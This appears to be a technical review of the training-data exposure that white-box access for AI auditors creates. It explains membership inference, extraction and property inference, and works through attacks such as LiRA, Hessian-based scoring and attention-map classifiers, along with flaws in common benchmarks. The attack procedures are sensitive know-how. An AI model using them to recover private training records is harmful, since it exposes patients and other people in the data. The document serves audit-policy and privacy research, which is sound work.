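# Training-data exposure through white-box access granted to model auditors

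## What auditors can be given, and what counts as exposure

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, for safety or legal compliance, by a person or body outside the company that developed it. Auditors can learn a good deal by asking the model questions, as any customer can, but many also ask for its weights, the signals that pass through it while it works, and copies saved earlier in its training. All of these are shaped by the training data, which may include private letters, medical records, copyrighted books, and material the developer would never show a competitor. An auditor who studies them may therefore learn something about that data, on purpose or by accident.

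### How training leaves a trace

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The calculation uses adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. To train the model, developers run it over real text, measure how wrong each prediction was, and adjust the weights slightly so that the same prediction would be better.

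Loss measures how wrong a model's prediction is. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss on a passage is the average over its tokens.

To bring the loss down, the training software computes a gradient, which holds one number for every weight: how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The software then moves each weight a small step the other way. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write the step in a form equivalent to this:

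θ(new) = θ(old) − η · Σ ∇ℓ

Here θ is all the weights together, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one training example, Σ is the sum over a small batch of examples, and η is a constant that sets the step length. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on both the prompt and the weights, and they disappear after the reply unless someone stores them.

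The privacy problem follows from the equation. Each training example pushes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that example, so text from the training set tends to end up with a lower loss than similar text from elsewhere. The difference may be very small for one document among billions. A gradient depends directly on the data used to compute it, so someone who has the gradient can try to reconstruct that data.

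### From text replies to the training set

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts what an auditor might receive into five categories, which later proposals have borrowed and adapted. One method it lists is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of new text.

| Category | What the auditor can do | Audit methods this allows |
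|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal numbers, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Run any computation on the model through an interface, but not copy the weights | Attacks that use gradients, study of activations, fine-tuning |
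| White-box | Do all of this with the weights in hand | The same methods, with no barrier to copying |
| Outside-the-box | Examine how the developer made the model: code, documents, training data, internal test results | Review of data and methods |

Authors define white-box access differently, especially on whether it includes checkpoints and training data, which matter a great deal for privacy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) excludes training data, as do Casper and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes it, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes both training data and checkpoints. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats an auditor who only collects replies from a checkpoint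 as having black-box access. A contract that grants "white-box access" therefore leaves much unclear about what the auditor will receive unless it lists the items.

The de facto category is meant to prevent the model from leaking by keeping the weights on the developer's servers. It protects the people in the training set much less, because tests for training data use the loss on a chosen passage, or activations and gradients, and an interface for serious auditing has to supply these or results that depend on them. Charnock and colleagues also focus on risks to the model, naming tampering, reverse engineering and theft of the weights as the dangers of deeper access.

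Auditors have good reasons to want more than a model's replies. They cannot try every possible input, but gradients show which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. Activations can also provide evidence that replies cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. Black-box testing can find instances of pandering, but if no classifier can recover a user's politics from the activations, the auditor has much stronger grounds for thinking that the model will not pander in this way. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed. The benefit of access varies with the task. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that access mattered more for detecting manipulation and lies than for measuring fairness. Cen and Alur favour more limited access.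 They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They consider black-box access the necessary minimum, partly because it puts less private data at risk, and think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary. Black-box access was still the norm for outside evaluations when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, although a few evaluators now work inside developers, as METR does at Anthropic.

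### Four kinds of exposure

The mildest kind of exposure reveals only that a record was in the training set. Working this out from the model is called membership inference. It hardly matters for a public web page, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data amounts to a diagnosis. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives the similar example of a model trained on records of loan defaults.

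Leaking the exact text of a training example is more serious than revealing that the example was used. Models memorize some of their training examples, and Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish two ways of recovering them. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to output the memorized passage. In reconstruction, the attacker calculates the example from the model's weights or intermediate values. Either can harm a person whose address appears in the passage or a publisher who owns it. Attackers often use membership inference as a step towards extraction, because after generating many plausible passages they need a way to identify which ones were in the training data.

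An attacker can learn a private fact about a person without recovering any text. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some things about the person, such as age and sex, and uses the model to guess another, such as a genetic trait. A model that has learned a true regularity about patients in general will help someone guess the trait of a patient who was never in the data. The guess therefore exposes training data only to the extent that it is more accurate for people in the training set than for people outside it.

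The make-up of a proprietary dataset is a different kind of secret, and exposing it usually harms the developer. Property inference is the attempt to learn facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of records with a certain sensitive attribute. These facts can be very specific. Carlini and colleagues cite a classifier trained on bitcoin logs that could reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had been patched against two well-known processor flaws. For a commercial language model, the valuable facts would be the data sources and their proportions.

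Researchers have demonstrated all of these using only queries. The survey by Kiribuchi and colleagues lists extraction as needing many queries but no internal access, and membership inference as possible with or without that access. The property inference studies it cites relied on internal information, but NIST cites others that did not.

### Routes from access to harm

An honest auditor may come across training data without attacking the model. Thousands of sampled replies may include a memorized telephone number, and a tool that lists the texts to which some part of the model responds most strongly may display training documents. Personal data can then end up in the auditor's notes. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry what they have learned from one to another.

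A dishonest auditor deliberately looks for training data, and may do so by combining queries that are each unobjectionable. Non-disclosure agreements and liability deter this to some extent because the auditor could lose their livelihood. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater danger, since rivals regularly try to recruit them. But their argument is about technical know-how, and it applies only weakly to the contents of a training set, which interest blackmailers and litigants as well as competitors.

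Contracts don't protect against a thief who takes over an auditor's account. The thief can do whatever the account permits, so protection has to come from limiting those permissions. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts that expire automatically and "least privilege", under which each auditor can reach only what the work requires.

The published report is the easiest route to overlook, because its readers need no access at all. Suppose a report gives the number of people with a diagnosis among fifty records, and elsewhere gives the number among the same records without one patient. Subtracting the second number from the first shows whether that patient has the diagnosis. NIST traces a line of research on this weakness back to Dinur and Nissim, who recovered individuals' data from published statistics. A large study of the same danger in its own tables led the US Census Bureau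 to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what results can reveal about any one record. Brundage and colleagues propose that the full audit report go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a redacted version for everyone else. Names are easy to redact, but it is much harder to see which combinations of figures reveal a person's data.

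### What the access adds

This exposure counts against white-box access only if the access increases it. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can extract training data even through an ordinary programming interface. The risk to weigh is therefore the success rate of an attack using the auditor's access minus that of the best attack available to a public user, measured on the same model and records. If a public user could identify five of every hundred training-set members and an auditor with gradients could identify six, access to gradients adds one per hundred.

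How much an auditor's access adds depends on what the public already has. Where a developer has published the weights, giving them to an auditor exposes nothing new. Some commercial services return token probabilities or offer fine-tuning, so their customers already have part of the access an auditor might be given. Even an auditor with only black-box access may have more than the public. Charnock and colleagues use that term to cover access to models before release, versions without safety training, and systems with their filters switched off. If one of those filters blocks recited text, the auditor may read passages that no customer would see.

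An auditor who receives the training data doesn't need an attack to extract it, so the remaining concern is ordinary confidentiality, meaning who may see the data and what may be released. Access to data also comes in degrees. At the low end of Charnock and colleagues' scale, a developer names the topics and websites it excluded; at the high end, it gives a quantitative breakdown and lets auditors query the data under controls. EleutherAI, a research group, tried such querying with OpenMined, a developer of privacy software. The outside evaluator wrote a search for three biological agents, tested it on mock data, and submitted the code for approval. The search flagged roughly 60 of more than 200,000 documents. EleutherAI inspected these and gave the evaluator only a summary, so the evaluator never read any of the training data. Even so, an evaluator in such an arrangement might infer something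 about the data from the results.

### Measuring an attack

A comparison between two attacks needs a measure of success, and the most common one can mislead. A membership test gives each record a score, higher for records that look more like training data; the simplest score is just a low loss. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfection. Take two tests, each tried on three members and three non-members:

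| | Scores of members | Scores of non-members | Pairs in which the member scores higher | AUC | Members found before the first false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 9, 5, 2 | 6, 4, 1 | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 1 of 3 |
| Test B | 5, 4, 3 | 6, 2, 1 | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |

The two tests have the same AUC, but Test A identifies one person with no mistakes, while Test B gives its highest score to a record that was never in the training set. The last column shows the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members found, at a false-positive rate (FPR) of zero. With thousands of records instead of six, researchers tolerate a few false alarms and report the TPR at an FPR of, say, 1% or 0.1%. Guessing flags members and non-members equally often, so a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 1% is no better than guessing.

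Carlini and colleagues argued for this measure using an image classifier. The simple loss test was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members at all. The test was better than chance overall because it could recognize images that were not in the training set, which poses little threat to privacy.

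Even with a good TPR, the chance that a flagged record was in the training data depends on how rare members are. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data, with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 1%. The test flags five members and 99 non-members, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct.

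## Membership inference: whether seeing inside the model helps in theory

In a membership test, an attacker who already holds a record, such as a letter or a photograph, tries to determine whether a finished model was trained on it. In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021), Ye, Maddi and colleagues describe this as deciding whether the model came from an "in" world, where the developer trained it with the record, or an "out" world, where the developer trained it without the record. If the weights hold more evidence of membership than the loss does, an auditor with white-box access can identify training records that a user who sees only token probabilities would miss. Theorists have argued both that the weights hold more evidence and that they don't.

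### Comparing the two hypotheses

Statisticians compare two hypotheses with a likelihood ratio:

Λ = p(observation | record in) / p(observation | record out)

A ratio Λ of 20 means that the observation is 20 times as probable if the record was in the training set as if it was not. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the records with the highest Λ finds at least as many members as any other test with the same false-positive rate, so the best possible attack is known in principle. The two probabilities are hard to calculate, however, because nobody can list all the models that training might have produced.

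The result also depends on what the attacker already knows. Ye and colleagues distinguish games in which the rest of the training data is uncertain from games in which every other record is fixed and only the target's presence is in doubt. An attack that succeeds in the second kind may fail in the first, and success rates from the two are not directly comparable.

The simplest attack ignores the ratio and flags every record whose loss is below some threshold. On the image classifier mentioned earlier, Carlini and colleagues found that this did no better than guessing at any false-positive rate below 20%. A model predicts a very ordinary sentence well whether or not it saw that sentence in training, so a single threshold for all records flags those that are easy to predict along with those the model memorized.

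Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by asking how *this* record behaves in models that did and did not train on it. The attacker cannot rerun the developer's training, so the attack uses reference models:

1. Collect data resembling the developer's, draw many random subsets, and train one reference model on each. Half of the models should have the target record in their subset.
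2. Ask each reference model for its confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Get the same score from the model under attack, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.

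Take two invented records, with a standard deviation of 1 for every curve:

| | Average score, "out" models | Average score, "in" models | Score from the attacked model | Loss | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual record | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.011 | 20 |
| Easy record | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0.002 | 1.1 |

A loss threshold would rank the easy record as more likely to be a member, but LiRA gives almost no evidence about the easy record and strong evidence about the unusual one.

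Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with 256 reference models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, it identified 1.4%. The loss threshold did no better than guessing on any of the three. The same reference models can be used for every record, since each record falls into about half of the random subsets. A version that needs less computation trains only "out" models and measures how unlikely the attacked model's confidence would be if it had not been trained on the record. This version identified at most a fifth fewer members.

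Those models had fitted their training data very closely, which helps the attacker. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on models trained with more safeguards against overfitting. The share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the share to 0.5% and made the model more accurate at classifying images.

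LiRA needs only a model's confidence or loss, not its weights. Carlini and colleagues began with a likelihood ratio over entire models, but they could not calculate it, so they used a ratio over losses instead. They did not show that the loss contains all the evidence of membership, and researchers dispute whether the substitution discards any.

### The argument that the loss is enough

In *White-box vs Black-box* (2019), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues argued that nothing is lost. Training is partly random, so the same data can lead to many different sets of weights. They assumed that the probability of ending with weights θ follows a Boltzmann distribution, a form borrowed from physics:

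P(θ) ∝ exp( −(1/T) · Σ mᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) )

Here ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on record zᵢ, and mᵢ is 1 if that record was in the training set and 0 if not. The temperature T sets how much randomness there is. The probability of a set of weights depends only on its total training loss, and a lower loss makes it more probable.

Now compare the world with the target record z₁ to the world without it. The other records contribute the same factor in both, so it cancels out. What remains depends on θ only through the loss on z₁, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio comes to

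s = (τ(z₁) − ℓ(θ, z₁)) / T

The threshold τ(z₁) is roughly the record's loss in a typical model that never trained on it. If τ is 2.0, the observed loss is 1.5 and T is 0.5, then s is 1, and the odds of membership are multiplied by e, about 2.7. A higher temperature T shrinks s, which fits the intuition that more random training reveals less. Like LiRA, the formula compares the record's loss with what would be normal for that record.

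On this account, the weights add nothing once the attacker knows the loss and τ. The theorem is narrower than its usual summary, "black-box attacks are as good as white-box attacks", because Sablayrolles and colleagues count an attacker who can read the loss as black-box. An auditor who sees only text replies can't read the loss, so in the terms used here the theorem compares white-box access with grey-box access. It also takes τ as given, and estimating τ may require many reference models. Weights could still help an attacker who can't train those models.

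The more serious objection is that the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. It assumes that the probability of a set of weights depends only on its losses, which means no other property of the weights can be evidence of whether an example was in the training data.

### What early experiments with gradients found

An earlier experiment had found some benefit from looking inside the model. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, reasoned that training pushes the gradient on each training record towards zero, so members should have smaller gradients than non-members. For each record they computed the activations, the output, the loss and the gradient in every layer, and fed these to a second neural network that learned to predict membership. To train it, the attacker needed examples whose membership was already known, which for CIFAR-100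 included 25,000 of the model's 50,000 training images.

The table gives the share of correct answers on an even mix of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50%. AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet are image classifiers. Texas-100 contains hospital discharge records, and Purchase-100 contains shopping histories.

| Model and data | Output only | With activations | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
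| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Small network, Texas-100 | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Small network, Purchase-100 | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Activations added almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers detect simple features common to all images, and that any information about membership in the later layers also appears in the output. Gradients added between one and seven percentage points. The gain was larger for DenseNet (25.6 million weights) than for ResNet (1.7 million), although the two had similar gaps between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones (18 and 16 percentage points).

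These figures don't refute the theorem. The output-only attack was weaker than LiRA, which came later, so the gradients may have made up for a poor use of the loss. The figures are also only averages. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) reports that white-box attacks of this generation found a smaller share of members than the best black-box attacks did at a very low false-positive rate.

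### Why the weights can hold more than the loss

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, challenged the Boltzmann assumption. The Boltzmann distribution describes a training method in which the steps shrink towards zero and the software adds carefully chosen random noise. Developers commonly use stochastic gradient descent, described in the previous section, or a variant of it. Its steps keep a finite size, and its randomness comes from which examples fall into each batch.

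Suri and colleagues argue that under stochastic gradient descent, the final weights scatter around a minimum of the training loss, and how widely depends on how sharply the loss curves there. Adding a record to the training set moves the minimum slightly. If the weights lie closer to the minimum with the record than to the minimum without it, that is evidence that the record was used in training.

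Suppose a model had a single weight. The training loss is lowest at a weight of 2.00 without the record and 2.10 with it, and training ended at 2.08. The squared distance from the final weight is 0.0064 to the first minimum and 0.0004 to the second, so the record was probably in the training set. An auditor could not locate the two minima from the loss on the record alone.

To locate the minima in a real model, the attacker needs the Hessian, a table of how the gradient changes as each weight changes, which describes the curvature of the loss. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives the distance and direction from the present weights to the minimum. The resulting score is the Inverse Hessian Attack. Leaving out two small terms that come from weight decay (a penalty on large weights), it is

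score = ℓ / (1 + μ) − (1/η) · (I₁ + I₂)

I₁ = (1/n) · ‖H⁻¹g‖²

I₂ = 2 · (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g)

In these formulas, ℓ is the loss on the target record, g is its gradient, G is the average gradient over the other training records, H is the Hessian, and n is the number of training records. η is the step length, and μ is the momentum, the share of each step carried over into the next. I₁ measures how far the record would move the minimum, and I₂ measures whether that movement lines up with the direction in which the other records pull the weights. Their sum, divided by n, is the squared distance from the weights to the minimum with the record, minus the squared distance to the minimum without it. When the weights are nearer the minimum with the record, the sum is negative and the score rises.

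Suri and colleagues measured how much each part of the score contributed, using a smaller version of Purchase-100 and a false-positive rate of 1%. I₁ alone identified 1.0% of members, which is no better than guessing, and I₂ alone identified 2.6%. Together they identified 17.6%, and the full score identified 20.1%. The two weight-decay terms made no noticeable difference.

The derivation assumes that training has settled into a steady state, that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped near the minimum, and that removing one record leaves the curvature unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect the last assumption to hold for ordinary records but not for extreme outliers, which are often the most exposed to attack.

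### How much the Hessian attack gained

The main comparison used three small datasets: Purchase-100, handwritten digits sorted into odd and even, and pictures of clothing. LiRA used 127 reference models for each model attacked, while the Hessian attack used none.

| Data | AUC, LiRA | AUC, Hessian attack | Members found at 1% FPR, LiRA | Members found at 1% FPR, Hessian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
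| Purchase-100 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Digits | 0.568 | 0.542 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Clothing | 0.578 | 0.594 | 3.0% | 4.1% |

The Hessian attack had a large advantage over LiRA only on the shopping data, where it found nearly three times as many members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 7.5% of the members there, compared with 1.0% for LiRA. LiRA was slightly ahead on the digits.

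All of these models were tiny. The network for Purchase-100 had 32 hidden neurons and roughly 22,500 weights, so its Hessian had about 500 million entries. A model with a billion weights would have a Hessian with a billion billion entries. Suri and colleagues also tried a method that avoids writing out the Hessian. It kept almost all of the attack's success but took 85 seconds per record, even on this small network. The attack was also fragile. On a four-layer network it found 1.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while LiRA found 25.2%. Changing one numerical setting raised the attack's result to 13.1%, but Suri and colleagues know of no way to choose that setting in advance.

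The attack also assumes that the attacker knows every other record in the training set, because G is an average over all of them. When Suri and colleagues supplied only part of the smaller Purchase-100 set, the results fell quickly:

| Share of the other records known | Members found at 1% FPR | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 6.5% | 1.6% |
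| 20% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

LiRA, which does not need this knowledge, found 9.6% and 2.8% on the same data. To beat LiRA, the Hessian attack therefore needs the attacker to know somewhere between 80% and 90% of the training set. An outside auditor who already holds nine-tenths of a developer's training set has little left to discover. Suri and colleagues recommend the method to people who have the data and want to measure how much a model leaks without training reference models, and do not offer it as a better attack for adversaries.

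The gain might also come from the extra knowledge rather than the weights. To check, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to an attack that uses only the loss, with 100 reference models for each record tested. It reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the Hessian attack. This suggests that the weights contributed but doesn't prove it, since a better loss-only attack might close the gap. Ordinary LiRA already did better in the same comparison, scoring 0.767 without the extra knowledge. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the best possible loss-only attack would do.

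Golbari and colleagues propose a different attack that needs neither reference models nor the developer's training settings. It relies on a theory that when a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its final weights are approximately a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. The attacker starts with a pool of candidates that contains some or all of the training set, computes a gradient for each candidate, and finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the model's weights. Candidates with large coefficients are probably members. Golbari and colleagues report that on three sets of small images, the attack outperformed others when the attacker lacked the training settings, and remained competitive when the pool held only a tenth of the training set.

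This may be the more realistic danger for an audit. LiRA works well when the attacker can train many models much as the developer did, which few outsiders could do for a large model. Even if the loss contained all the evidence in principle, the weights might let an auditor extract it without training those models. Results on language models, covered in the next section, are needed to tell whether this happens at scale.

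Both theorems concern an attacker who sees only the final weights. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives a likelihood-ratio test for an attacker who sees the weights at every training step. The test subtracts each set of weights from the next to get the update, then checks whether the update includes the target record's gradient. Records whose gradients differ most from the average are the easiest to detect.

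### What a flagged record proves

As the earlier example of 10,000 records showed, most flags can be wrong when members are rare. If π is the share of candidates who are members, the chance that a flagged record really is one is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Applied to the Purchase-100 results, this gives:

| Attack | FPR | TPR | Chance that a flag is correct, 1 candidate in 100 a member | The same, half of candidates members |
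|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian attack | 1% | 13.7% | 12% | 93% |
| LiRA | 1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 82% |
| Hessian attack | 0.1% | 7.5% | 43% | 99% |
| LiRA | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9% | 91% |

An attacker who checks a long list of names at the 1% setting will be wrong about most of the people flagged, with or without access to the weights. The white-box result is much more informative at the stricter setting, though the attack still misses more than nine in ten members. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect membership, perhaps from an appointment card or a leaked email, starts closer to the right-hand column, and even LiRA can make them nearly certain.

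These calculations assume that the attacker can set the false-positive rate exactly. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose the threshold using the attacked model's own records and knowledge of which ones are members, which a real attacker doesn't have. They instead chose it using the reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On the CIFAR-10 models with extra safeguards against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. When one candidate in a hundred was a member, an average of 67% of flagged records were members, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across models.

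### When membership itself does harm

An attacker must already hold a record to test whether a model trained on it. Someone who has a clinic's letter stating that a patient has HIV therefore learns little more from finding that a model trained on the letter. Membership inference does harm when being in the training data reveals something the record doesn't, as with the rare-disease study mentioned earlier. Routine blood results may not show that a patient has HIV, but if the model trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, membership discloses the diagnosis.

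Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, accept that such cases exist but think researchers exaggerate the threat. An attacker often knows only a few facts about a person, such as age and postcode, and several people may share them. The matching record might therefore belong to someone else, so the person can plausibly deny being in the training set unless it covers the whole population, in which case membership is no secret. The review also covers 61 pairings of a black-box attack with a dataset. Only 16 were reliable, meaning that at least 95% of the records flagged as members would be members if one candidate in ten were. No attack was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model that did not overfit.

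The deniability argument is weaker when the record is distinctive, as a full set of blood results or a long personal letter usually is. The 95% standard suits someone who has to prove a claim, but an employer may turn down an applicant on a much weaker suspicion. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that less certain results can provide leads. Their review also covers only attacks that use a model's outputs, so it doesn't address what an auditor with the weights could do.

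For a public web page, even a perfect test shows only that the developer's software collected the page, along with billions of others. That may help a copyright owner in a dispute with the developer, but nobody learns anything new from it about the people the page describes.

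## Membership inference on language models: the measurements

The image classifiers in the previous section were usually trained on each picture many times. A large language model may be trained on a document only once, among billions, so any one document should leave a fainter trace. Some researchers report that attention patterns or gradients identify training texts almost perfectly, while others find that published attacks do no better than guessing. Much of this disagreement comes from how they chose the texts that the model was not trained on.

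### What thousands of reference models achieve

LiRA takes a lot of computation on language models because it compares a record's loss with its loss in reference models, each of which needs its own training run. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on public web text and used 128 for each attack. In the main test, they trained each model for one pass over its text, with 20 tokens per weight, a ratio meant to produce the best model for a given amount of computation.

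| Weights in the model (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than random guessing on every model but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Larger models were not consistently more exposed, though they had also trained on more text. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones were more exposed.

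Training on the same text more than once raised the attack's AUC. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the whole training set and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, which kept the total amount of text the same. For a 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. However, at the strictest false-positive rates, the share of members found did not rise and sometimes fell, so the AUC overstates how much the most damaging kind of exposure grew.

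Even the attack's most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked most likely to be training data for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were. Half of all candidates were members, so random guessing would have found about 500. If only one candidate in 100 had been a member, about 2% of the attack's most confident guesses would have been right. Results for individual texts also varied with the random order of training, and longer texts and those seen late in training were easier to detect. How easily the attack detected a text did not correlate with how easily an attacker could extract it, so a model with a low AUC may still reproduce its training data.

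The experiment used only the loss, which leaves open whether a model's internals hold more.

### Near-perfect scores from internal signals

In a language model, attention sets the share that each token contributes to the calculation for another token. Each layer produces several attention maps, which are tables of these shares. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, expected training texts to produce more concentrated and consistent maps than texts the model had not seen. Their attack measures how the maps change from layer to layer and when the attacker drops words, replaces words or puts an unrelated passage before the text. The attacker then trains a small neural network on texts whose membership is already known to learn which measurements indicate training data.

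The attack reached an AUC of 0.996 against a Llama model with 13 billion weights on WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia passages. It found 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best competing attack, which used token probabilities, found 13.3%.

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights by one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss on the candidate text, the reverse of a training step. It records the loss, the model's score for the correct answer and a summary of the activations, each before and after the step, along with how far the activations moved. A simple classifier combines these seven numbers. Across three models and three sets of questions and answers, the AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.9998. The gradient step contributed little, though, since removing all the measurements taken after it lowered the AUC on a Llama model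 only from 0.960 to 0.950.

Other attacks use the model's activations rather than its weights. *LUMIA* (2024) trains linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a layer's activations, to separate members from non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. An attack with internal access to these models beat a grey-box attack by 0.062 AUC on average. The activations helped this attack less than its most useful input, which was how the loss changed as the attacker masked more words. Removing that input lowered the AUC by 0.130.

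### A classifier that never sees the model

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. The dates make the labels reliable but also make the two groups easy to tell apart, because a passage about a 2023 election can't come from a 2016 article. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, who trained a classifier on only the words in each passage. It found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5% without consulting a language model. That was far more than the best attack then proposed found on the benchmark. A high score on WikiMIA is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorized anything.

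MIMIR, another common benchmark, has a subtler flaw. Its members and non-members both come from the Pile, a public training collection, but its designers removed duplicates within the training set and not within the held-out set. They compared held-out texts only with the training set, so a rare document with two held-out copies keeps both, while one with two training copies keeps only one. Wang and colleagues report that word counts alone can distinguish members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86 on some parts of MIMIR.

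The problem is especially serious for attacks on internal signals. Attention maps and activations depend on the text as well as on the weights, so a classifier trained on them can learn to recognize a date or a subject. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, correct for such differences by giving more weight to the non-members that most resemble members. They applied this to a loss-based attack on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The correction removed most of the apparent signal from arXiv, GitHub and PubMed texts, where the groups differed most. It made less difference to Wikipedia, Hacker News and general web pages. The attention attack does best on the same three kinds of text:

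| Texts | Difference between members and non-members | AUC of the attention attack, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Large | 1.00 |
| PubMed | Large | 0.97 |
| arXiv | Large | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | Smaller | 0.73 |
| Hacker News | Smaller | 0.72 |
| Web pages | Smaller | 0.71 |

This is consistent with the attack partly recognizing the kind of text, but it isn't proof, since Even and colleagues tested a different attack on a larger Pythia model. Zaree and colleagues also found that removing duplicates from the training data barely reduced their scores, and concluded that deduplication is a weak defence. But a classifier that had learned differences in style would give the same result.

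The gradient-step experiment has a similar weakness. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on questions with their answers, which were the members. The non-members were facts from after the model's original training, or questions paired with plausible wrong answers. They regard the two groups as coming from the same distribution, but a classifier could score well by separating true answers from false ones. A model usually gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" as the capital of France, whether or not anyone fine-tuned it on that question.

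### Tests on matched texts

Wang and colleagues used checkpoints to compare members and non-members fairly. Because developers shuffle their data before training, the texts a partly trained model has already seen come from the same mixture as those it will see next. For Pythia, the team took a checkpoint about 95% of the way through the first pass and treated earlier texts as members and later ones as non-members. Classifiers given only the text scored between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected from a clean split.

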